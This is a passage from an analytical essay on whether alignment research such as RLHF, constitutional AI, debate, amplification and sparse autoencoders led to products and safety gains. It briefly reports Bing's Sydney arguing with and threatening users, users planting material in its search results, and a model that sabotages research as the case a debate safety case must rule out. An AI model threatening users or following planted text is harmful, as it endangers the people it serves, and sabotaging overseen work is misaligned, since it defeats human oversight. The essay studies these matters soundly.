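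Schulman's alternative goes beyond imitating good dialogues, because people would have had to keep correcting the model's outputs, which he said "looks a bit more like RL". The training of text-davinci-002 also relied on human ratings of model outputs, gathered for the same project. So whether OpenAI needed RLHF depends on what the term means. OpenAI could probably have managed without PPO and a reward model, though with some extra effort and some loss of quality. But if RLHF means, more broadly, training a model on people's judgements of its own outputs, nobody in this argument has pointed to a comparable product made without it.

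Habryka thought that the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was a better test. Microsoft launched it in February 2023, using an OpenAI model. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, argued with users and threatened some of them. In the discussion of *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggested that Microsoft had skipped RLHF and hurriedly fine-tuned the model on sample dialogues. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what the next best method would have produced, and the result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

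Gwern later declared the hypothesis confirmed. Much of the evidence quoted in the discussion is indirect, such as a Microsoft presentation that described only supervised training, and a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the model needed more training. But even if Gwern was right, Sydney is a poor test of Christiano's claim. One commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA also lacked RLHF but didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did, and concluded that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney also read search results during conversations, and some users planted material for it to find. By March, Microsoft said that some of its improved Bing models had RLHF, in line with Habryka's prediction, but it had changed the prompts and other training at the same time.

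Sydney does support the narrower point that averages can make two methods look similar when one of them occasionally fails spectacularly, and that a large company may care more about those failures. Another commenter guessed that supervised training and RLHF differ modestly in how well they produce good answers, and more in how well they prevent bad ones. This would fit most of the evidence on both sides, but nobody in the discussion had a controlled comparison that could confirm it.

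### Would someone else have built it?

Christiano also argued that RLHF would have been developed without the alignment researchers. There is good evidence that others were already exploring the idea. Besides TAMER and its successors, Ouyang and colleagues list work from 2016 to 2020 that used human feedback as a reward for translation, dialogue and story-writing. Christiano thought that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have moved to language models after GPT-3 whatever the alignment team did, and would then have built RLHF or something equally good.

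Habryka was unconvinced by that example, since Schulman cared about safety too. He looked for companies with no connection to Christiano's group that had built RLHF by themselves before ChatGPT, and found none. Anthropic had built it, but with many of the same people. DeepMind's Sparrow, a research chatbot from September 2022, is also weak evidence for Christiano's view, because DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving had since moved there. In the roughly two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, companies with plenty of money and a motive to make chatbots useful had not built something like ChatGPT first.

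This is decent evidence that alignment researchers brought RLHF forward, perhaps by a year or more, but weak evidence that it would never have happened without them. Companies might have been slow because the models were only just becoming good enough to be worth the trouble, and Christiano expected someone to do the work once it mattered commercially. Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF had been inconsistent, telling him that the work was too unimportant to speed up AI and also that it might not happen without them. Christiano answered that doing it early was valuable because it let people start sooner on the problems that came next. He later conceded that the strongest argument against his work's impact was that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, so he could have waited.

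A head start can be worth a great deal to a company even if the invention was inevitable. OpenAI had ChatGPT on the market while its rivals were still preparing their own chatbots. But RLHF was only one reason for that lead. Schulman's team and its decision to build a chatbot also contributed.

### What the case supports

In 2026 RLHF is one of several training stages. Lambert teaches it together with instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning). RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from the same course, adds a stage in which models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. That stage improves reasoning and can lead to models that carry out long tasks on their own. RLHF makes answers more flexible and engaging, but the lecture still treats supervised training as a necessary foundation. So RLHF has remained part of training for four years, but much of the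 recent growth in what models can do comes from elsewhere.

The best evidence on profit is about costs. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that more alignment work was a better investment at the time than larger models, at least for the kinds of requests their customers made. A company that can serve customers with a model a hundredth of the size saves a lot of money. But that comparison is again with plain GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and the paper doesn't estimate how much more customers would pay for the improvement that RLHF added. The training figures also leave out several years of salaries and the failed prototype.

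The early safety gains were real but uneven. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic, and when asked to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it was better at following instructions. The supervised model was the least toxic in the researchers' tests, although they suspected this was partly because its answers were short or broken. InstructGPT mostly did not refuse harmful requests, but later versions of RLHF trained models to do so.

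Some of RLHF's limits come from the people whose judgements it relies on. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and for most comparisons the company paid for only one opinion. When InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer listed several theories attributed to experts, then added that there was no hard evidence for any of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came from their own instructions, which told labellers to reward humility. The flaws in a more capable model's answers may be much harder to spot than the flaws in this one. Christiano hoped that methods built on RLHF would deal with this problem, so whether his research succeeded in improving safety depends largely on what became of those methods.

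## Is constitutional training a second, independent success?

Constitutional training is a success if success means being used, but it depended heavily on RLHF. It reached a product far sooner than RLHF did, largely because it could build on that earlier work. Much of it also addressed problems that assistants already had.

### How the 2022 method works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without asking anyone to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained with RLHF only for helpfulness, so it usually complied with harmful requests.

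In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model what is harmful, unethical or illegal about its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. They ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the hack. Each round of criticism and revision follows one of 16 written principles, picked at random. The researchers ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts, more than three-quarters of which a language model had written. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

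In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, reads both answers and a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. It answers a multiple-choice question, and the researchers turn the probabilities it gives to the two options into a label:

label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

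If the feedback model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, the label for A is 0.75, meaning A is probably better. These graded labels worked much better than recording only the winner. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it became overconfident, so the researchers kept those labels between 0.4 and 0.6.

A preference model learns from the labels and serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds exactly as in RLHF. The AI labels covered only harmlessness. The researchers used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40 percent of the preference data.

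### What the tests found

Crowdworkers compared the models by holding conversations in which they chose between two models' answers at every turn. The researchers converted about 10,300 choices on helpfulness and 8,100 on harmlessness into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained entirely on human feedback. They were also almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often answered sensitive questions with a canned refusal.

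The test favoured the new method, however. When Anthropic collected its earlier human labels, it asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasion. For the new tests, it told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Crowdworkers therefore judged the human-feedback model by a standard that conflicted with its training data. That model's harmlessness rating fell late in training, even though a separate automated score showed it becoming steadily less harmful. Bai and colleagues disclose the change and suspect that it explains the fall. They did not collect new human training labels under the new instructions, so their results don't separate the effect of AI feedback from the effect of the changed instructions.

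Some of the method's distinctive parts mattered less than its name suggests. Using more principles didn't noticeably improve the harmlessness scores of revised answers, although the researchers thought it made the answers more varied. For large models, asking for a revision without a criticism first worked almost as well. The criticisms were often wrong. In a conversation about stealing from a grocery store, the fourth criticism was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. Overtrained models also became preachy, or told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

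### Was the research speculative?

*Constitutional AI* came out on 15 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), and had already launched Claude with the method by then. RLHF had taken about seven years to go from research to product.

Bai and colleagues gave four reasons for the work. They wanted to find ways for AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, including ones that might exceed human abilities. They also wanted an assistant that explained its refusals, principles that people could read, and a way to change a model's behaviour without collecting new human labels. The first reason is a classic concern of alignment research. Anthropic was also building an assistant, and the other three reasons would have appealed to any company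 trying to improve one.

Constitutional training is better described as alignment research with an obvious near-term use than as speculative research or product work relabelled as alignment. Evasive answers and expensive labels were already problems, and a better assistant had a known commercial use. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" states its alignment motive in its first sentence. The method's success is therefore little evidence of how often alignment research without an obvious near-term use leads to products.

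The principles themselves show the mixture of motives. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the 2023 version, lists 58. Four are inspired by Apple's terms of service and cover matters such as privacy and deception. Fifteen others deal mostly with worries about advanced AI, such as a desire for power, and one of these is the question of which response is "less existentially risky for the human race". So some speculative concerns made it into a product, although we can't tell from the list whether those fifteen principles changed anything a customer would notice.

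### How closely it depends on RLHF

In a short explainer, Anthropic presented constitutional training as a new approach and RLHF as the "current industry standard". The researchers more modestly called their work an extension of RLHF. They used RLHF to make the starting model helpful, kept human labels for helpfulness, and reused the rest of the RLHF training process. Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI*, a blog post from soon afterwards, also treats the method as an update to RLHF.

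Two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Amodei helped lead development of the reinforcement-learning software used for it, and Christiano is thanked in its acknowledgments for discussions. But the main ideas came from Jared Kaplan, who had not worked on the 2017 paper, so the 2022 work was more than the same team repeating itself.

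Both methods also became practical only once language models improved. Bai and colleagues found that models became much better at identifying harmful answers as they got larger, and predicted that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival preference models trained on human labels. A company that could train such models was well placed to make either method work.

The connection matters for the same reason that a second oil strike next to a productive well says less about exploration than a strike on another continent. Suppose someone is unsure whether 20 percent of speculative agendas succeed or only 2 percent. If an agenda chosen at random succeeds, that result is ten times as likely under the higher rate. A second, unrelated success would raise the ratio to a hundred. But suppose that, once RLHF had worked, constitutional training had an even chance of success whatever the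 general rate. Its success would then be equally likely under both rates, and the ratio would stay at ten. (Advocates didn't choose their cases at random, so even ten is too generous.)

Constitutional training could have failed if models had turned out to be poor judges of harm, so its success is some evidence beyond the success of RLHF. That success also makes RLHF look like a better investment, because part of the return on an agenda is the later work it makes possible. In the venture capitalist's version of the argument, constitutional training is better counted as adding to the size of RLHF's success than as a second success.

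### Can AI feedback replace human feedback?

Bai and colleagues never compared human and AI feedback with everything else held equal. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google came closer in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained versions of one small model with human labels and with labels from a larger model, then asked people to judge the results. For summaries, people preferred the AI-feedback version to a model with only supervised training 71 percent of the time, and the human-feedback version 73 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63 and 64 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and when people compared the two versions directly, they preferred each about equally often.

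People rated 88 percent of answers from the model trained with AI feedback as harmless, compared with 76 percent for human feedback and 64 percent for supervised training. Evasiveness is unlikely to explain the gap, because the raters assessed each answer separately and an evasive answer can be harmless. However, the human labels came from Anthropic's early data, collected in the same period as those in the 2022 comparison. Both results may therefore partly reflect weaknesses in Anthropic's early labelling, and a comparison with newer human labels would be more convincing.

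Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The AI labels matched people's choices between summaries 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than people agree with one another (73 to 77 percent). That comparison is somewhat generous to the AI, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident. Agreement fell to 63 percent when they used the smallest model to label the summaries.

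The experiment also leaves out much of constitutional training. The researchers did not have a model criticise and revise its answers, and their judge followed task instructions instead of a constitution. The results support the idea of AI feedback, but they can't show that written principles or self-criticism add anything to it.

Later work has found drawbacks as well as savings in using AI feedback. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. Random human errors tend to cancel out as a company collects more labels, but more labels from an AI judge won't correct a consistent bias towards a certain kind of bad answer.

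The method may also be harder to use with small models. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters. Attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 40.8 percent less often, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 9.8 percent, and it showed signs of model collapse, in which a model deteriorates from training on flawed AI-written text. Zhang measured these changes against an untreated baseline, so they don't show whether human feedback would have done better.

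### What companies took from it

AI feedback has spread well beyond Anthropic. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats constitutional training as one kind of AI feedback and says developers now also use AI judges to evaluate models and to score answers that no program can check. The Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model using principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

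Some later work keeps the written principles but uses them differently. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block attempts to get harmful material out of a model. The filters are trained on artificial examples generated from written lists of harmful and harmless topics. In a controlled test, adding examples from the harmless list made the filters more than 40 percent more robust, probably because it helped them distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. This is good evidence that written rules can produce useful training data. But the filters are separate from the assistant, so the result can't show whether constitutional training improves the assistant itself.

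Anthropic has also changed the original method a great deal. In January 2026 it replaced Claude's list of principles with a document that explains the reasons behind them. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, reports that the document is more than 35,000 tokens (words and word fragments) long. In 2023 Anthropic found that longer, more specific principles tended to work less well. By 2026 it thought that models needed explanations to apply principles in unfamiliar situations.

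Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude uses it to write example conversations and rank possible answers, which can then help train later models. Outside evidence came in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of the text before it was public, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was part of the model's training. Anthropic's use of the constitution in training is therefore well established, but its current method is quite different from the one it tested in 2022, so the 2022 results don't show that the current method works.

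In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models, which Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described as a constitution of sorts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). It would forbid the models to resist correction or shutdown. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so the draft shows that the idea of a written constitution has caught on, but it is not another case of constitutional training reaching a product.

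### Sales and safety

No public evidence isolates the effect of constitutional training on Anthropic's sales. Anthropic has used the method on Claude since 2023, so no sales figures exist for a similar Claude trained only with human feedback. Customers may choose Claude for its manner, its coding ability or its price, and revenue figures don't distinguish between these reasons.

The direct savings on labels were probably small at first. If a human comparison cost a dollar, replacing the 183,000 harmlessness comparisons in the 2022 paper with labels at a tenth of the price would have saved about $165,000. Expert labels can cost far more than the dollar assumed here, but a company that trains large language models would barely notice $165,000. The ability to change a principle and retrain without waiting for thousands of new human judgements may well have been worth more, though Anthropic has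 not published an estimate of its value.

The evidence on safety is better for today's harms than for future ones. The experiments suggest that AI feedback can make a model's answers less harmful, and Anthropic said in 2023 that constitutional training had drastically reduced toxicity in Claude's answers. It gave no figures, and its later models combine the method with many other safeguards. In 2026 the company warned that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and that its training methods might fail as models become more capable.

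Anthropic also called the original work a successful example of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. But crowdworkers could tell whether an answer was harmful, and the researchers relied on them to show that the method worked. The experiment therefore showed that AI can take over a job people can do, which saves money, but not that it can supervise work that people can't reliably judge.

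Bai and colleagues wrote that, for the harder job, the supervising model would have to keep pace with the model it supervises and remain aligned itself. RLHF similarly assumes that human raters can recognise good performance, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes. If neither human raters nor an AI judge can recognise it, both methods may fail together, so, as with profit, they are not independent successes for safety.

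### A payoff from older ideas?

An advocate could reply that this account starts too late. Alignment researchers were looking for ways to stretch scarce human judgement long before Anthropic had an assistant to sell. Bai and colleagues cite two 2018 proposals, amplification and debate, as earlier plans for this, and Dario Amodei co-authored both. On this view, constitutional training was quick because it drew on an older, more speculative programme, and its success belongs partly to that programme.

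This argument has some merit. The aim is clearly the same, and the overlap in people makes the inheritance more plausible, though it also weakens the case for independence. But a shared aim is weak evidence that the earlier research was necessary. Constitutional training does not have AI systems debate each other or break hard questions into easier ones, as amplification does. The model's criticism of its own answers, which most resembles those ideas, made little difference for large models. The high price of human labels also gave companies a commercial reason to try AI feedback, and Lee and colleagues gave this as their reason for studying it.

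Perhaps the older work deserves credit for getting Anthropic to try the idea early. But then the agenda being counted would be scalable oversight as a whole, which began years before Claude, and its record would have to include what happened to amplification and debate.

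## What became of the methods RLHF was meant to lead to?

In 2018 the researchers behind RLHF proposed three methods for supervising work that people cannot reliably judge unaided: debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. These methods make a good comparison group for RLHF because they came from the same few people and companies at about the same time. Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the papers on debate and amplification at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had worked with them on the 2017 RLHF experiments, led the paper on recursive reward modelling at DeepMind. If capable researchers with rich employers could reliably turn speculative ideas into products, these methods should have become products too.

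RLHF handled the easy case, in which people can recognise good behaviour even if they can't demonstrate it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip, which a person can't demonstrate but can judge. The researchers thought people would need AI systems to point out flaws in answers that were too subtle for a person to notice.

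### How the methods work

In a debate, two AI systems answer a question and then argue in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. Irving and colleagues imagine someone asking where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport, because each side has a reason to mention whatever the other left out. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

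A short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 (2^20) and gives a count for each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, so Bob names that half and Alice has to divide it again. After 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime, instead of checking a million numbers.

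Irving and colleagues wrote a debate of two turns as

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means that, for question q, Alice can find a statement x that the judge H will accept whatever reply y Bob makes. Longer debates add more alternating turns. With perfect players, a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out perfect play in board games of limited length. The researchers called this an analogy, since real judges are fallible and real AI systems don't play perfectly. The analogy also assumed that the honest side could carry out exponentially long computations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side needs far less computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more.

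In amplification, a person and an AI model work as a team. The person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the team's answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant in the next round. For example, the question might be where the top card of a 64-card deck ends up after a machine shuffles the deck 64 times, always in the same way. The person can ask where the card is after 32 shuffles, and then where a card in that position goes after 32 more. A model that can follow one shuffle can help with questions about two, and once it has learned to answer those it can help with four, reaching 64 after six doublings. Many of the proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) build on this scheme.

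Recursive reward modelling uses AI to help people judge answers rather than produce them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so simpler models, already trained on human feedback, summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. A person uses these reports to judge the novel. Once trained, the novel-writing model could help people evaluate something harder still. Leike and colleagues described their method as a form of iterated amplification and left open whether one model's mistakes would grow in the training of the next.

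### From toy problems to whole novels

The first tests were small. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a model learned five kinds of algorithmic puzzle, one of them much like the card problem, almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of solved puzzles. But a computer program broke up the questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can divide messy real questions into useful parts. This was the main doubt about the method, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment didn't resolve it.

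Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59 percent of the time. Debate raised this to 74 percent when the judge could still pick any of the ten digits and the lying program did not have to commit to one false digit. With that commitment, accuracy reached 89 percent, but the judge then had only two digits to choose between, so comparing this figure with 59 percent overstates the benefit of debate. The researchers also played a similar game among themselves with photographs of cats and dogs. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but left formal tests with people for later.

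OpenAI's most ambitious attempt to apply these ideas was a system for summarising books. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, said that amplification and recursive reward modelling had directly inspired it, and Christiano and Leike managed the team. A program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. People trained the model with written examples and comparisons, but at each step they had to consider only the short text given to the model. The researchers estimated that judgements from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

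The final test used the 40 most popular books published in 2020. Two paid workers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15 percent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events. Some mistakes came directly from breaking the task up. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which had not seen the rest of the chapter, summarized this as a marriage proposal.

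The recursive part of the training was disappointing. Training on every level of summary worked no better than training on only the lowest levels, using just the opening part of each book, and the last large model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Errors also accumulate from level to level. In a hypothetical case where each of three levels kept 90 percent of what mattered, the final summary would keep only 73 percent.

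The project was meant to go beyond RLHF, but it provided good evidence for ordinary RLHF and rather weak evidence for its successors. For summaries of single passages, a model trained on 10,000 human-written examples and about 10,000 comparisons beat one trained on 20,000 written examples, and people made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote examples. This is a fairer test than most of the evidence in the later argument between Christiano and Habryka, because it holds the amount of human data roughly equal. The result counts somewhat against Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF.

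### Does debate help a weaker judge?

In early debate experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue about long reading passages, but neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. Others then reported promising results with AI debaters on the same reading test, according to a review of this work by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

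Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran a much broader test. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine sets, and four models of varying strength acted as judges. The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge answered alone. In the other, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy was meant to imitate RLHF at its worst, when people can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

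Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions, but its advantage over having the judge answer alone was much less consistent. On reading questions, where only the debaters could see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but letting the judge read the article worked better. On questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, debate gave GPT-3.5 a statistically significant benefit and Gemini 1.0 Pro no clear benefit. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when judging debates between copies of itself than when answering alone. Longer debates didn't help.

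An adviser who is wrong half the time is also easy for debate to outperform. When the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right on 88 percent of the reading questions and 84 percent of the questions without an article or picture. Judges tended to believe this adviser whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they were much better at catching a wrong answer but a little more likely to reject a right one.

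Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges with a single AI adviser are right 95 percent of the time when the adviser is right and 20 percent when it is wrong, and that with debate these figures are 85 and 50 percent. If the AI is right 84 percent of the time, judges are right 83 percent of the time with the single adviser and 79 percent with debate. Debate makes judges more accurate only if the AI is right less than 75 percent of the time. A company whose models are usually right would have little commercial reason to use debate, even if it were the safer method for the cases that worry alignment researchers most.

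Kenton and colleagues considered their results weakly promising. They had only prompted the models to debate, whereas the theory concerns debaters trained on the judge's verdicts. They also suspected that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than weigh arguments. These are reasonable excuses, but after six years debate still lacked a convincing advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

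Later work has not removed the doubt. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the evidence from human and AI judges in much the same way, reporting that debate does better than an adviser who is wrong half the time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a 2025 theoretical analysis of when debate can withstand obfuscated arguments, which hide a mistake among so many steps that an honest opponent can't find it. Irving and colleagues had also worried in 2018 that judges might believe whatever they already wanted to. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers had a model write debate speeches with the same facts and conclusions in different styles. Their conclusion is in the title. If judges do respond to style, training AI systems to win debates could make them persuasive without making them honest.

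In 2025 supporters of debate still treated it as a plan. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) set out four things a company would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI from sabotaging the research it does: that the AI is good at debating, that being good at debating implies it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Each of these claims still depended on unsolved research problems.

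### Did the next thing ever come?

None of these papers reports that a company trained a released model by debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. The book summariser was a research project, and Kenton and colleagues trained no models. Companies don't publish everything about how they train their models, so their use of all three methods is unconfirmed.

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, recalls that Christiano, Irving and Leike defended their work on RLHF as preparation for a better way of supervising AI. He judges that this successor more or less "never came". He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research of this kind, and says that neither went very far. In his account, Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI models instead of finding ways for people to verify what those models did. Ngo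 isn't a neutral witness, because he is arguing that alignment researchers talked themselves into speeding up AI, but his description of OpenAI draws partly on his time there.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied in the comments and defended starting with RLHF on scientific grounds. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have known whether the arguments helped or whether human labels alone would have done as well. He also said that he publishes less than he used to because some of the work applies obvious techniques to Anthropic's own training system, some would reveal company secrets, and some makes the models more commercially valuable.

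That last remark suggests that scalable oversight, broadly understood, may already be earning money in ways outsiders can't measure. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) also lists an "amplified oversight" team at Google DeepMind, so the general aim has survived at two leading companies. But Marks didn't say that his team uses any of the three methods from 2018, and it may be pursuing the same aim by other methods.

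### Too early, or wrong?

The researchers may have been too early. In his 2023 exchange with Habryka, Christiano said his big miscalculation was expecting debate and decomposition to start working interestingly on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was off by a factor of about a hundred. Outsiders have estimated that Curie had about 7 billion parameters, which would put the necessary size at around 700 billion, four times that of the largest GPT-3. If so, both sizes of model in the book experiment were too small.

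RLHF, too, had to wait for better language models. But Christiano's forecast of how soon its successors would work was off by a factor of a hundred, even though he was right that RLHF itself would work. An error that large is also a warning about the judgement of people who choose speculative agendas, even very good researchers.

Model size also becomes a weaker excuse for debate's results as models improve. The debaters in the 2024 study were far more capable than GPT-3, and stronger debaters raised the judges' accuracy only slightly. Those models are now old, and a fair test would have to train current models to debate. In 2023, Radhakrishnan reported promising results from training debaters, though on a single reading test. If debate still offers little after a proper trial with today's models, its supporters will find it hard to blame the models' size.

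### Which descendants count?

Another defence of the 2018 programme is that parts of it have reached products under different names. The examples usually given are critique models, AI-assisted grading and process supervision.

There is good reason to count critique models, which look for faults in other models' answers, among the methods RLHF was meant to lead to. Irving and colleagues described a system that points out flaws in answers as the step just before debate, and Leike and colleagues suggested having one AI criticise another's plan for an evaluation. Kenton and colleagues list 2022 work on self-critique as a proposal for scalable oversight, alongside amplification and recursive reward modelling. The idea was clearly part of the research programme, although that doesn't prove that every company using a critique model got the idea from it.

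The claim is weaker for AI-assisted grading. Recursive reward modelling was meant to help a person judge better, while an AI grader often replaces the person. The cost of human labels was also reason enough on its own to try AI graders. Even constitutional training is only loosely linked to the 2018 proposals, although its inventors cited two of them.

Process supervision rewards a model for each sound step in its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. Like amplification, it replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones, but that similarity doesn't show that it came from amplification. Wu and colleagues traced the idea of breaking tasks into parts to machine-learning papers from 1992 and 1993, and noted that language researchers already used it widely, so someone could have arrived at process supervision without having heard of amplification.

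The book summariser has the clearest ancestry, since its makers named both methods it came from, but as far as their paper shows, it never became a product. AI grading is widely used, but its ancestry is much more doubtful. To credit the 2018 programme with a commercial payoff, an advocate needs a method with both clear ancestry and commercial use, and critique models seem the most promising place to look.

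How heavily the three methods should weigh against RLHF depends on whether they are counted separately or together. Counted separately, they and RLHF make four agendas, of which only RLHF is known to have reached use. But Ngo calls the three proposals "maybe-probably-equivalent", and Leike and colleagues classed their own as a form of amplification. If the three are one agenda, then one agenda out of two is known to have reached use. Someone who treats constitutional training as an extension of RLHF's success should be equally willing to treat these three as versions of a single attempt that is still under way.

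## Which company agendas were dropped, and why?

Since 2023, AI companies have closed several safety teams and cut back at least one large agenda, for different reasons. Google DeepMind tested an agenda and found it disappointing. OpenAI reportedly denied a team the computing power it had promised. Sometimes a company splits a team's work among other teams, and sometimes the team never did technical research. Only a disappointing test is good evidence that the research itself didn't work, so not every closure is a failed bet to contrast with RLHF.

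### How a sparse autoencoder works

Google DeepMind tested the agenda of using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study what goes on inside AI models. A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers would like each number to stand for one concept, but each usually responds to several unrelated ones. A popular explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own direction, or mixture of numbers. This can work if only a few concepts come up at once.

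An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation x, computes a much longer list z, and uses z to rebuild x:

z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The function f sets most of the entries in z to zero. Each column of D is the direction for one component, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is mostly a sum of a few directions. In a common version, training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

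The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer components active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs that turned lists of 2,304 numbers into 73,728 components, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time.

Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should find. They work out what a component represents by reading the texts that activate it most, usually with a language model's help. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give examples of these concepts in *Position*, including Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. Anthropic found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into its answers. Some researchers hoped eventually to list everything a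 model represents, so that they could check it for dangerous thoughts as well as bad behaviour.
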